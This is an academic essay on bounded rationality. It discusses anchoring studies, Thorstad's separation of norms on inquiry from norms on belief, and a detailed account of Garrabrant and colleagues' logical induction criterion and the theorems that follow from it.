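In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and another saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 in the first group and 512 in the second. The right answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that the students multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted upwards from the result, but not far enough. The first two multiplications give 336 in descending order but only 6 in ascending order.

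With only five seconds, it is sensible to stop early. The size of the errors is harder to defend, because a student who knew that such estimates tend to be too low could have multiplied hers by ten with almost no extra effort.

In another experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median estimate was 25% when the number was 10 and 45% when it was 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect. If people weighed how much an error mattered against the effort of thinking, as Tess does, payment should have made them adjust further from the number.

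Later experiments were more favorable to the resource-rational explanation. In 2005, Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich found that payment makes people adjust further from a starting point they thought of themselves, but not from one the experimenter supplied. In 2010, Joseph Simmons and colleagues found that payment also increases adjustment from supplied starting points if people are sure which direction to adjust in. In experiments published in 2018, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues varied the cost of time and the cost of error separately. With both kinds of starting point, people adjusted less when the cost of time was high and more when the cost of error was high.

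In *Inquiry under bounds (Part 4)* on The Brains Blog, Thorstad argues that many anchoring biases result from fully rational thinking. His example is someone estimating when George Washington was born. She starts from 1776, the year of the Declaration of Independence, and works backwards using what she knows about his age. Her answer will probably be close, but on average it will be too late.

The time and effort that thinking takes are a better explanation of why someone makes an error than of why her errors lean in one direction. Tess couldn't correct her order because she didn't know which way it was wrong. But someone who starts from 1776 knows that Washington was born well before then, and if she also knows that she tends to stop too soon, she can subtract a few more years without further thought. Thorstad could answer that people rarely get enough feedback to learn how far they usually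 fall short. That is plausible for historical dates, but less so for estimates that people make every day.

### Thorstad's separation of inquiry and belief

Simon's definition makes the rationality of behaviour depend on the deliberation behind it, and many theorists of bounded rationality have extended it to beliefs. *Inquiry Under Bounds* (Thorstad 2024) develops a theory of the deliberation that does not change the norms on belief. Thorstad summarises the theory in *Inquiry under bounds (Part 3)* on The Brains Blog. Because inquiry is an activity, he judges it as a consequentialist judges any other activity. An inquiry is right if, given the person's total evidence, no alternative has better expected results. The results include knowledge and understanding as well as health and money. For the inquiry to be rational, the person must also be responding to the reasons that make it right,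 rather than getting it right by accident.

Thorstad's theory doesn't require rational beliefs to have good results. It is compatible with evidentialism, the view that a belief is rational if and only if the person's total evidence supports it and she bases it on her evidence. An inquiry can therefore be rational when the resulting belief is not, or the reverse, and his paper *The zetetic turn and the procedural turn* gives an example of each ("zetetic" means "concerning inquiry").

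Loeb is mildly curious whether Mainz has more people than Lübeck. The first two dozen facts he thinks of all suggest that it does, so he concludes that it does. Unluckily, everything he knows about the two cities, taken together, favours Lübeck. His inquiry was sensible for a question he hardly cares about, but according to evidentialism his belief is irrational.

Gertrude, who runs security for a shop, has seventeen hours of video of a customer she suspects of stealing. One hour of it gives her extremely convincing evidence of theft. She watches the other sixteen anyway and reaches the same conclusion. Her belief is rational, but most of her inquiry wasted time.

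If beliefs inherited their status from inquiries, we would have to deny something in each case, either that wasting sixteen hours is irrational or that a belief has to fit the person's total evidence. Thorstad prefers to "deny nothing". In The Brains Blog's *Inquiry under bounds (Part 5)* (2024), he adds that people could have avoided many of their irrational attitudes only by inquiring irrationally, in which case the fault lies in the attitude rather than the person.

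Thorstad also applies the theory to logical omniscience. Perfect play in chess follows from the rules, but nobody can compute it. A player with five minutes on the clock should look at a few promising lines and then move. He argues that the benefits and drawbacks of thinking further can determine how many consequences of her beliefs a person has to work out. Whether Nora has to calculate her digit of π would depend on what the digit was worth to her and how long the calculation would take.

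But this answer addresses what Nora should do. If coherence still governs her credences, they are irrational until she is certain of the right digit, which she can't work out in an hour. Thorstad holds that rationality can't require an inquiry beyond a person's abilities. If the same limit applies to credences, rationality can't require Nora's to be coherent. Otherwise, he needs to explain why abilities matter for inquiry but not for belief. Separating norms on inquiry from norms on credences is easier to accept in Loeb's case, because he could have gone through everything he knew about the two cities, though it wasn't worth the trouble.

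Staffel's comments on the book appeared in *Philosophical Studies* in August 2026. Her theory of unfinished reasoning makes a complete separation between norms on reasoning and norms on credences look doubtful. A transitional attitude is pro tem rational only if the person is using a permissible process, so a bad process can make the attitude irrational. The two views are compatible if "permissible" concerns how a process handles evidence and not how much time and effort it takes. Gertrude's method is then permissible, since watching the video is a good way to find out whether somebody stole something, and her credences during the sixteen wasted hours can be pro tem rational. A detective who relies on horoscopes is using an impermissible process, even if consulting them takes no time or effort. On this reading, though, wasting time and effort can't make a process impermissible, so we need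 a separate norm to criticise Gertrude for carrying on.

### When a good method produces an absurd belief

The more cases a program has to cover, the more likely it is to go badly wrong in one of them. Thorstad's example is a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people answer that the ball costs 10 cents. The correct answer is 5 cents, because if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat alone would cost $1.10. People seem to replace "$1.00 more than the ball" with "$1.00" and then subtract.

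Thorstad thinks these people may be managing their thinking well. They take longer and feel less sure than people who get a version of the puzzle without the trap, which suggests they sense the risk of error. They also can't check everything. If a shortcut works in 98 cases out of 100, an error costs $20 and a check costs $1, then skipping the check costs 40 cents on average and saves a dollar. Someone who never checks will sometimes wrongly believe that the ball costs 10 cents, but her policy is still the right one.

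A theory on which beliefs inherit their rationality from the policy behind them implies that this belief is rational. Thorstad finds this unacceptable. He evaluates the policy, the reasoning and the belief separately, so the policy may be rational while the reasoning and the belief are not. The economist Frank Knight wrote in 1921 that sometimes "the rational thing to do is to be irrational". We can accept this observation without paradox if we call the policy rational and the belief irrational.

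One of Thorstad's arguments for calling such beliefs irrational is that people withdraw them when someone points out the mistake. But people also withdraw reasonable beliefs when they learn that they were mistaken. Priya's belief that her train would leave at 9:10 was reasonable until she heard the announcement and gave it up. A better argument is that the person with the bat and ball has all the information she needs and could check her answer in seconds. A theory of rational belief should let us criticize her belief on those grounds, even if she was right not to check.

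Thorstad also describes a mother who borrows too much. She is so busy finding money for food and electricity that she gives little thought to repaying the loan, and her family loses its home. Thorstad thinks that she divided her attention rationally but that taking the loan was irrational, partly because her family can blame her for it. This is weak evidence, since people can blame someone unfairly. The distinction still matters because some political philosophers think that people should bear the costs of their own irrational choices. Whether their view applies to the mother depends on whether they are judging the choice itself or how she came to make it.

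Experimenters who test whether people choose consistently usually see only the choices. Rizzo and Whitman (2018), in *Rationality as a Process*, argue that such static tests can mistake someone who is still working out her preferences for someone who is irrational. We would make the same mistake about Jack if we looked at his beliefs about the shop and ignored the reasoning that was correcting them. Judging the reasoning separately from the beliefs would not have helped the mother or the people who got the ball's price wrong, because they had finished reasoning.

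### Does inquiry have standards of its own?

Three philosophers discussed *Inquiry Under Bounds* in a symposium on the website Syndicate, and Thorstad replied to each.

Alexandra Peláez objects that an inquiry can be good or bad as an inquiry, whatever it is worth overall. Looking into a conspiracy theory may waste an afternoon, but the person doing so can still weigh counterevidence carefully or ignore it. Thorstad replies that he can accept this, because calling an inquiry good of its kind doesn't imply that anyone ought to inquire that way or that it would be rational to do so. He also points out that one of Peláez's examples, a shopper choosing a cereal, concerns a decision about what to buy. If a standard such as relevance applies there too, it isn't a special norm for finding out what is true.

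The reply keeps his theory consistent but makes it a poor guide to how well someone has reasoned. A quiz might pay $1,000 for any answer given within two seconds, right or wrong. The best way to inquire would be to blurt out whatever comes to mind, even if it rests on a fallacy, and Thorstad's theory correctly recommends this. We would still want to say that the contestant reasoned badly, and for that we need standards like those Peláez describes. We also need them for Hlobil's boiler example, because one of the two inferences is fallacious regardless of how much effort it takes or what it leads to.

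Z Quanbeck objects that Thorstad's theory fits poorly with his aim of showing that many apparent mistakes are rational. On Thorstad's theory, an inquiry is rational only if nothing else the person could do would be better. People spend a lot of time on celebrity gossip when they could be finding out how to help others. So even someone who balances speed and accuracy perfectly may be inquiring irrationally, because she shouldn't be looking into the question at all. Quanbeck proposes several standards, so that an inquiry could be rational as a way of learning the truth or of serving the person's own goals without being the best use of her time.

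Thorstad answers by distinguishing two ways in which a theory can ask too much:

- **It may be hard to tell what the theory requires.** He says that every theory that tells people to do what is best has this problem, and that people can often find a good option even when they can't find the best one.
- **It may require large sacrifices.** He thinks that extra standards would make this worse. The philosopher Derek Parfit ate cold meals and read philosophy while brushing his teeth. A standard concerned only with learning might require everyone to do the same, and Thorstad would "rather eat a good meal".

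The second point is fair if each new standard is a requirement that people have to obey. But Quanbeck could treat the standards as ways of assessing an inquiry and use the overall standard to make the final decision. Thorstad's reply also leaves a gap in his defence of heuristics. The experiments on anchoring show at most that people divide their effort sensibly once they have a question, and the table for Tess shows when to stop calculating, not whether she should be painting the hall. If rationality comes in degrees, as Thorstad allows, he can call these inquiries fairly rational, but he set out to show more than that.

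Jeremy Shipley supports the separation by arguing that a belief is supposed to match the world, so only evidence counts in its favour, much as only guilt makes blame fitting. But the evidence doesn't settle how much evidence is enough, and Shipley thinks that practical and moral considerations can affect this threshold. Thorstad regards the proposal as compatible with his view and takes no side on it. He mentions critics who think that high stakes affect related attitudes, such as accepting a claim for practical purposes, rather than belief itself.

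Shipley's proposal would narrow the gap between inquiry and belief, because if a trivial question requires less evidence, people who stop early on trivial questions will more often have rational beliefs. Loeb's belief would still be irrational, since Loeb's total evidence favoured the other city and no threshold can make a belief rational when the evidence is against it.

### Choosing how to think

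The table for Tess left out the cost of drawing up the table. If thinking is expensive, so is thinking about how long to think, and this threatens a regress. (The regress for humble reasoners came from repeated allowances for error, whereas this one comes from repeated choices of method.)

Thorstad gives the example of someone deciding how much to save for retirement. The first description of her problem, D₀, has only amounts of money as options. But she could also deliberate in various ways before choosing an amount, so a fuller description, D₁, includes those ways of deliberating. D₂ adds the methods she could use to choose among them, and so on without end. Each description seems better than the last because it is fuller, but it also makes the problem harder to solve.

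Some economists have looked for a solution at the limit of the series. Barton Lipman proved that, after enough repetitions, usually uncountably many, the problems converge on one that includes every option the person has. Philippe Mongin found that his version has a solution only if the person's way of deliberating leads to the same action whatever the facts are, and so fails to respond to evidence. Even where a solution exists, no human being could consider the problem it solves. The philosopher Jon Elster proposed that people should eventually stop deliberating and settle for something good enough. Thorstad replies that this assumes what we need to explain, because people also have to choose what counts as good enough and when to stop.

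In his view, the saver faces several separate problems, and each can be answered without first answering the others. There is a best amount to save given her evidence, a best way to deliberate about that amount, and perhaps a best way to choose how to deliberate. The series ends at higher levels, either because she can't control her thinking there or because the best thing to do there is nothing.

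Tess's two types of job show how this can happen. Always taking four steps costs her $8.50 on average. If a quick check told her which type of job she had, she could take three steps on the easier ones and five on the harder ones, for an average of $8.00. So the check is worth at most 50 cents. If it costs a dollar, she should skip it and take four steps. That is true whether or not she works it out, so she can do the right thing without first working out whether to check.

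This answers the worry that nothing would be rational for her to do, but it doesn't explain how she could tell what is rational. Thorstad requires a rational inquirer to respond to the reasons for her method, so choosing four steps by chance isn't enough. He suggests that people manage their thinking mostly through feelings, such as a sense that an answer is right or that something has gone wrong, rather than through beliefs about their own reasoning. A feeling that further work would hardly change the figure could lead Tess to stop at about the right point without calculating whether more steps were worth the effort.

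Someone else can also choose in advance. Russell and Subramanian describe a class of designs for which a programmer can find the bounded-optimal settings efficiently, and discuss how a system might learn good settings from experience. Finding the settings takes the programmer time too, but this can be worthwhile if the program is used many times. Suppose Tess would otherwise take three steps on every job, and finding out that four are better would cost her $100. Taking four would save her an average of $1 a job, so she would get her money back after a hundred halls. If she has only one hall to paint, she should rely on her sense of when to stop, though it comes from past jobs and may mislead her in a building unlike any she has painted.

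## A market in mathematical sentences: logical induction

Tess learned when to stop from jobs on which she later found out how far off her estimates had been. People who guess at mathematical claims can learn in the same way, because proofs eventually settle many of the claims. Logical induction, a theory Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, sets a standard for this kind of learning. It applies to a reasoner who thinks about mathematics forever while proofs arrive slowly, and it treats her credences as market prices.

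Suppose Nora is immortal. Every morning she publishes a price between $0 and $1 for each sentence in a formal language of arithmetic. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so her price for a share is her credence in the sentence. Anyone can trade shares with her at these prices. The prices fill a spreadsheet, with a row for each sentence and a column for each day. The spreadsheet records what Nora already thinks, not what she could work out. For example, most people already know that 1+1+1+1 is even, but they would have to count to tell whether a sum of fifteen ones is.

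### Traders and exploitation

The theory rests on five definitions:

- **Pricing:** a rule that gives every sentence a fraction from 0 to 1 and that some computer program could calculate. It is one column of the spreadsheet.
- **Market:** an endless sequence of pricings, one for each day, that a single program could produce.
- **Deductive process:** a program that publishes a finite list of sentences each day and never withdraws any. On day n, for example, it might list every theorem of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, that has a proof of at most n characters.
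- **Trader:** a sequence of trading strategies, one for each day. A strategy fixes how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell, given the prices up to and including that day. The amounts must vary continuously with the prices, so that a tiny change in a price never causes a sudden jump in an order.
- **Efficiently computable trader:** a trader whose strategy for day n a program can write out in a number of steps that grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or 5n³.

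The value of a trader's holdings depends on which sentences are true, and that may not be known yet. Suppose that one day Nora sets prices of 90 cents for "1+1=2", 5 cents for "1+1≠2" and 98 cents for Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Omar, a trader, buys four shares in the first sentence and sells three in the second and one in the third. He pays $3.60 and receives $1.13, for a net cost of $2.47. If the deductive process has already published "1+1=2", his holdings are worth at least $3, so he is at least 53 cents ahead. If it has published nothing, he could still be wrong about all three sentences, in which case his four shares would be worthless and he would owe $4 on the shares he sold, leaving him $6.47 behind.

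For each day, Garrabrant and colleagues therefore consider every way of labelling the sentences true or false that respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with everything the deductive process has published so far. These labellings are the possibilities still open that day. A trader exploits a market if its possible net losses, across all days and the possibilities open on each, have a fixed limit but its possible net gains do not. A market meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

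Suppose Nora prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day, Omar buys one share a day, and the proof appears on day 11. By the end of day 10, Omar has spent $5 on shares that could be worthless, given what has been published so far, and this is the furthest behind he will ever be. From day 11 every share he owns is worth $1, and after 1,000 days he is $500 ahead. His gains have no limit, so he exploits the market.

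A trader can also exploit a market without holding shares in any sentence that is ever proved. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but neither A nor B. Omar buys ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once the deductive process publishes "A or B", his shares are worth at least $10 in every open possibility, although he doesn't know which sentence is true. If Nora keeps offering those prices, he can repeat the trade forever.

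This standard is much weaker than a ban on Dutch books. Nora can lose $90 to a bookmaker who knows her digit of π, even a million times, and still meet it. She fails only if an efficient strategy with limited risk could make her losses grow without bound.

### Why the prices settle down

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price a logical inductor assigns to each sentence approaches a limit. The criterion's definition does not itself require this convergence.

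Suppose the price of some sentence keeps falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents forever. Omar buys one share when the price is below 40 cents, sells it when the price next goes above 60, and repeats. Each cycle earns him at least 20 cents. He never owns more than one share, so he is never more than 40 cents behind, and after 5,000 cycles he is at least $1,000 ahead. Because the cycles never stop, he exploits the market, so a logical inductor cannot have such a price. The same argument works for any two price levels, however close, and a price that doesn't cross back and forth forever between any two levels must converge.

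Omar's strategy breaks the rule about continuity, because he buys a whole share at 39.9 cents and nothing at 40.1. The full proof uses a trader who buys and sells gradually. With Omar's numbers, this trader would start buying when the price dropped below 45 cents and own a full share by the time it reached 40. He would start selling above 55 cents and own nothing by 60. Each cycle would then earn him at least 10 cents, which is still enough. He also has to limit himself to one share. If he bought 10 shares in the first cycle, 100 in the second and 1,000 in the third, he would make a profit every time, but the amount at risk would grow without limit, so he would no longer count as exploiting the market.

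The limiting prices are also coherent. If the price of a theorem settled at 90 cents, a trader could wait until the deductive process had published it and then buy one share a day, gaining about 10 cents each time. A trader can exploit a violation of the addition axiom by making three trades at once. Suppose the deductive process has shown that A and B cannot both be true, and the prices settle at 30 cents for A, 40 cents for B and 60 cents for "A or B". The trader sells one share each of A and B for a total of 70 cents and buys one share of "A or B" for 60. The payout he owes on the first two shares will always equal the payout he receives on the third, so he keeps 10 cents and can repeat the trades the next day.

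If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its limiting price lies strictly between $0 and $1. Suppose the price sank towards zero instead. A trader with a single dollar could spend up to 50 cents on one share when the price fell below 50 cents, up to 25 cents on another when it fell below 25, and so on. He would accumulate shares without limit and never spend more than his dollar. The deductive process never refutes the sentence, so it always leaves open a possibility in which each share is worth $1.

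By the definition, this trader exploits the market, although he may never receive a cent. The comparison with money is weakest here, because Nora's losses exist only in possibilities that nobody can rule out. The example is better read as a criticism of her certainty, since she treats a sentence as refuted when no proof will ever refute it.

### Learning a pattern before the proofs arrive

Garrabrant and colleagues think the main attraction of logical inductors is that their credences become reasonable long before proofs appear. A reasoner can easily become certain of every theorem eventually. She could start with every credence at 0 and raise a credence to 1 whenever a proof appeared, but she would have no useful opinion about a theorem before then. Even full coherence in the limit was already achievable by 2016, because Abram Demski had described a computable method with that property in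 2012.

Suppose a slow program takes a whole number as input and always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms do not prove this in general. They do prove it for each particular input, since one can run the program and write down what happens. The run takes a day for input 1, ten days for input 2, a hundred days for input 3, and so on, but writing down the sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" takes almost no time.

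The provability induction theorem covers this case. If an efficient program can list a series of sentences that are all theorems, a logical inductor's price for the nth sentence on day n approaches $1 as n grows. Suppose Nora instead charged less than 90 cents for the nth sentence on day n, for infinitely many n. Omar could buy one share, wait for the proof, collect a profit of more than 10 cents and then look for the next share under 90 cents. His waits would get longer, but his total profit would still grow without limit. He doesn't have to understand the program to do this, as long as he is willing to bet that the pattern will continue.

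Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, and the source of the sentences to Srinivasa Ramanujan, who was famous for stating results without rigorous proofs. In their version, Hardy verifies enough of Ramanujan's claims to begin trusting later ones, even when he is far from being able to prove them.

They describe such learning as happening "in a timely manner", which means that, for any margin of error, there is a day N after which the price of the nth sentence on day n is always within that margin of its target value. On the spreadsheet, with the sentences in order, these prices lie along the diagonal, which holds sentence 1 on day 1, sentence 2 on day 2 and so on. Pairing sentence n with day n matters less than it may seem to, because the theorem holds for any series that an efficient program can list, including sentences 2, 4, 6 and so on. The prices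 of sentence 2n and sentence n² therefore also have to be nearly right by day n once n is large enough. The theorem does not give a value for N, which may be enormous.

### Ten per cent for an unpredictable digit

Nora began with a credence of 0.1 in each possible value of her digit of π. Logical inductors also arrive at 0.1, but only for digits that are hard enough to predict. A program can calculate the nth digit of π in a number of steps polynomial in n, so a trader could know on day n whether that digit is a 7. Once n is large, a logical inductor's price on day n for the sentence "the nth digit of π is a 7" must therefore be close to $0 or $1, not 10 cents.

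Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use digits much further out, taking the position of the nth digit from the fast-growing Ackermann function. In its usual version, the first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth is a number with more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe. It is easy to write down "the digit at the nth of these positions is a 7", but there is no known quick way to tell whether it is true.

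They call a series of sentences pseudorandom with frequency 10% if 10% of them are true in the long run and no efficient method, even one that consults the market's prices, can pick out an infinite selection with a different frequency. If the sentences about remote digits are pseudorandom, a logical inductor's price for the nth sentence on day n approaches 10 cents. If the price stayed at 8 cents, a trader could keep buying and gain 2 cents a share on average, since one share in ten would pay $1. At 12 cents, he could profit by selling instead. Once the deductive process settles a particular digit, the price of that sentence moves towards $0 or $1.

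The result depends on an unproved assumption about π, but it gives Nora's credence a defence that the betting argument for coherence could not. Although 0.1 is incoherent, it is the only price that an efficient trader cannot exploit in the long run when the digits are unpredictable.

The theory also gives a sensible answer in a case where calibration is misleading. Suppose a series of sentences is divided into blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each block has its own remote digit of π, and all the sentences in the block are true if that digit is even and false otherwise. A reasoner who can't predict these digits should have credence 0.5 in each sentence. Now suppose the block of 1,000 turns out true and the block of 10,000 turns out false. At least 90% of the sentences up to the end of the first block are true, but at most 10% of those up to the end of the second are. Her credences look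 badly calibrated at both points, although there is nothing wrong with them.

A logical inductor learns to price each of these sentences at about 50 cents, provided that no efficient method predicts the digits. Garrabrant and colleagues prove good calibration only where the frequency of true sentences approaches a limit. If that happens among the sentences priced at about 80 cents, about 80% of them are true.

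### Seven sentences, three of them true

Suppose a slow calculation picks three winners from seven tickets every day. Each day's draw has seven sentences, "ticket 1 wins", "ticket 2 wins" and so on, and exactly three of them are true. Nora can write the sentences down immediately but will not finish the calculation for years.

By a theorem called affine coherence, a logical inductor learns to make the seven prices for the nth draw add up to about $3 by day n. If they added up to $3.50, a trader could sell one share in each sentence, pay out $3 when the result was known and keep 50 cents. If they added up to $2.50, he could buy one of each for the same profit. He doesn't need to know which tickets win to make either trade. If nothing distinguishes the tickets, the prices might be about 43 cents each. If Nora then discovers that ticket 5 loses, its price falls to zero and the other six have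 to rise to an average of about 50 cents.

"Affine" describes the relations the theorem covers, which are linear equations and inequalities among the truth values of sentences, with true counted as 1 and false as 0. The theorem applies to any such relation that holds throughout a series of cases, as long as an efficient program can list the cases. Implication is an example, because if A implies B, the value of A is never greater than the value of B. Hacking asked a reasoner to respect only the implications she had established, whereas a logical inductor comes to respect the later ones in a series before their proofs can be found.

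Nora's seven prices of 43 cents are coherent with one another under the rule "exactly three win", but not with arithmetic as a whole, which already determines the three winners. Affine coherence is an exact version of Good's idea of a weaker coherence for limited reasoners. It requires consistency with the patterns that someone could efficiently point out, without requiring the answers.

### Trust in later credences

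The language of arithmetic can describe computer programs, including the one that sets the market's prices, so some arithmetical sentences are about the market itself, such as "on day 1,000 the price of A is above 70 cents". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor learns to price sentences about its current prices accurately, apart from an error that shrinks towards zero, provided the sentences can be listed efficiently.

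They also prove that, in the long run, the price of the nth sentence on day n approximately equals the market's expected value, on day n, for that sentence's price on a chosen later day. If Nora charged 30 cents for such sentences while expecting to charge 50 cents for them next month, Omar could buy now and sell then.

Detective Fletcher's case illustrates such a condition. Halfway through her reasoning, she had a credence of 90% that Fred was the murderer. The condition would allow her to expect to change her mind, but not to expect her credence to fall on average. She could think there was one chance in ten of ending up at 2% only if her other possible conclusions averaged about 99.8%, because 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.998 is about 0.9. This is more specific than Staffel's requirement that an unfinished credence be "suitably attuned" to the reasoning so far. But the theorem holds only in the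 long run and over a series of sentences, so it cannot show that 90% was the right credence for Fletcher at that point.

Another theorem is called self-trust. Suppose Nora's price for a conjecture is 30 cents, and she is asked how likely the conjecture is, supposing that next year she will charge more than 95 cents for it. Roughly speaking, a logical inductor learns to assign a probability of at least 95%, treating the high future price as evidence that the conjecture is true. This is compatible with Hedden's view, which gives a person's opinions at other times no more weight than a stranger's. Next year Nora will have seen more proofs and done more thinking, which would be good reasons to trust a stranger too.

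Self-trust has to allow for paradoxical sentences, such as "on day 100, the price of this sentence is below 50 cents". If Nora charges less than 50 cents for a share on day 100, the sentence is true and the share is worth $1; otherwise it is false and the share is worth nothing. If she learns on day 90 that her price on day 100 will be exactly 50 cents, she should conclude that the sentence is false, even though her later self will charge 50 cents for it. The theorem therefore replaces the sharp condition "above 95 cents" with one that phases in gradually around the threshold, so that she can distrust an exact price in a paradoxical case and still trust her later prices in general.

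Over a series of such sentences, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 50 cents so closely that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with an accurate brain scanner asking how confident you are in the claim "At ten o'clock tomorrow, your confidence in this claim will be below 80%." As ten o'clock approaches, confidence that the claim is true pushes your credence down, and confidence that it is false pushes it up. You end up so near 80% that you cannot tell which side of it the scanner will show.

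### Building a market that no efficient trader can exploit

The theorems would be of little interest if no market met the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such a market exists for every deductive process, and they describe a program that produces it. The difficulty is that the problem is circular, since traders see the day's prices before they place their orders, and the prices have to be ones at which those orders make no money.

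For a single trader and a single sentence, the circle is easy to break. Suppose Omar's order is 0.6 minus the price, so he buys a tenth of a share at 50 cents and sells a tenth at 70. Nora can charge 60 cents, at which he doesn't trade and so gains nothing. If he wants to buy at every price, she can charge $1, and he can't profit because the share is worth at most that. This works only because orders must be continuous. A trader who bought the paradoxical sentence at any price below 50 cents and sold it at any price from 50 cents upwards would make a profit whatever Nora charged.

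With many sentences, we can raise the price of everything Omar would buy and lower the price of everything he would sell, keeping every price between $0 and $1. This adjustment is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices Omar buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so he cannot gain. A program may not be able to find them exactly, but it can search until it finds prices at which he gains at most $1/2 on day 1, $1/4 on day 2, $1/8 on day 3 and so on. His total gain then never reaches $1.

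The market has to withstand every efficient trader, not only Omar, and there are infinitely many, so the program pools them. It can list them all by pairing every possible program with every polynomial time limit and ignoring any strategy that is not ready in time. On day 1 the pool contains the first trader on the list, on day 2 the first two, and so on.

In a pool, one trader's unlimited losses could cancel another's unlimited profits. To prevent this, the program replaces each trader with a series of copies that have different budgets. The copy with a budget of b dollars scales down its orders whenever they might put it more than b dollars behind. The copy of trader k with budget b gets a weight of 1/2^(k+b) in the pool. With these weights, all the copies together can never lose more than $2.

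Suppose the third trader on the list could exploit the market while always risking less than $4. Its copy with a $4 budget has a weight of 1/2⁷, or 1/128. By the time that copy was $12,800 ahead, it would have added $100 to the pool, and all the other copies together could have taken away at most $2. The trader's profits have no limit, so the pool's would have none either. But every morning the program treats the pool as a single trader and sets prices at which the pool gains almost nothing. The pool never gets $1 ahead, so it does not exploit the market, and therefore no trader in it does.

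The program works without understanding what the sentences mean. The deductive process gives it only lists of facts about numbered sentences, such as that either number 92305 or number 19666 is true. The traders don't have to predict anything about mathematics either. One might just compare the price of a sentence with the price of its double negation, then buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one. Each such trader forces the prices to follow one simple logical rule.

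### How much computing power an inductor needs

Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend the program for practical use and describe its running time as "abysmal". Faster versions may exist, but a logical inductor has to be slower than the traders it withstands, as the paradoxical sentences show. Suppose an efficient trader could calculate each day's prices in advance. If the price of the sentence "on day n, my price is below 50 cents" was going to be 30 cents, the sentence would be true and the trader could place an order to buy it. If the price was going to be 70 cents, the sentence would be false and the trader could sell it. The trader would gain at least 50 cents each time without having to react to the price, so the market would not be a logical inductor.

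The theory is claimed to describe good reasoning by limited reasoners. Nora is limited because she cannot foresee every proof, but she needs more computing power each day than any of the traders she faces. The polynomial limit applies only to the traders. One can weaken the requirement on her by considering only weaker traders, such as those that need no more than about n² steps on day n. Garrabrant and colleagues note that this would give "dumber" inductors that run faster. How good a reasoner has to be would then depend on which traders she has to withstand, and the theory does not specify which.

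Logical induction also doesn't answer Savage's question about when more thinking is worth the effort. Tess had to decide whether a fourth step of calculation was worth $1.50. A logical inductor never makes such decisions. It keeps assigning probabilities to more and more sentences, and nobody can direct it to concentrate on Goldbach's conjecture because something depends on the answer. Garrabrant and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, though they suggest that a system that chose what to think about might use a logical inductor to find out which facts were relevant.

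### A norm on sequences, compared with conditionalization

The criterion applies to the whole sequence of prices, not to the steps by which Nora arrives at them. In their shorter 2017 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues present it as a criterion for algorithms that assign probabilities, but the definition refers only to the prices. The only condition on the sequence's origin is that it be computable, which means that some program could produce the prices, whether or not Nora follows that program.

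Conditionalization also doesn't specify the reasoning steps, but it relates the credences held just before a piece of evidence to those held just after, so two columns of the spreadsheet are enough to reveal a violation. Whether a trader exploits the market depends on all the columns, because exploitation requires his profits to grow without limit.

The two norms also differ on what may change a credence. A logical inductor's prices can move on a day when the deductive process outputs nothing new, because the program has considered more traders. The criterion therefore permits the changes of mind, by Nora and by Einstein, that violated conditionalization. Garrabrant and colleagues claim only a weak solution to the problem that Einstein's case raises. A logical inductor gets better at finding patterns in what it has already seen, but it does so by trying every efficient method in turn, which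 explains little about how Einstein came up with general relativity.

When E is proved, the criterion does not require the new prices to follow from the old ones by conditionalization. Early prices may be too disorderly for that. On day 17, a market might charge 12 cents for "X and E" and only 1 cent for E, which would make the probability of X given E 1,200%. Garrabrant and colleagues cap such ratios at 100% and prove that replacing each day's prices in a logical inductor with its prices conditional on E produces a logical inductor for the original axioms with E added. Conditional credences therefore still guide what to think on the supposition that E is true, but not every change of credence has to follow conditionalization.

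### Reception

Garrabrant and colleagues claim only that their criterion captures "a portion" of what good reasoning about logical facts involves. Their main argument for it is that many other desirable properties follow from it. They listed properties that philosophers and mathematicians had proposed for a good reasoner under logical uncertainty, including calibration, approximate coherence and self-trust. They designed logical inductors to have only two of these, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten others follow. Bayesians have long defended coherence in a similar way, by showing how many attractive results follow from a ban on Dutch books.

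The argument has some force, because nobody built the ten properties into the definition. How much depends on whether Garrabrant and colleagues prove the versions people wanted. Most of their theorems concern only the long run, but somebody who asks for a well-calibrated adviser probably wants one who is well calibrated this year. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that there is "ample room to disagree" about properties that hold only in the long run.

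Much of the recent interest in the theory comes from mathematics and computer science. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine 2026), a survey that invites mathematicians to work on problems about AI, presents logical induction as one way to assign probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Levine's example is computer programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma after reading each other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and two copies of FairBot provably cooperate with each other. But a FairBot with limited time to search either finds a proof or doesn't, and it can't be fairly confident that its opponent will cooperate. Levine suggests that a program could treat "my opponent will cooperate" as one of the sentences in the market and use its price as a credence while the search for a proof continues.

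That is a natural use for the prices, but the guarantees are poorly suited to a game that the program plays only once. They would be more useful for a program that faced an endless series of opponents and could learn how its earlier predictions turned out.

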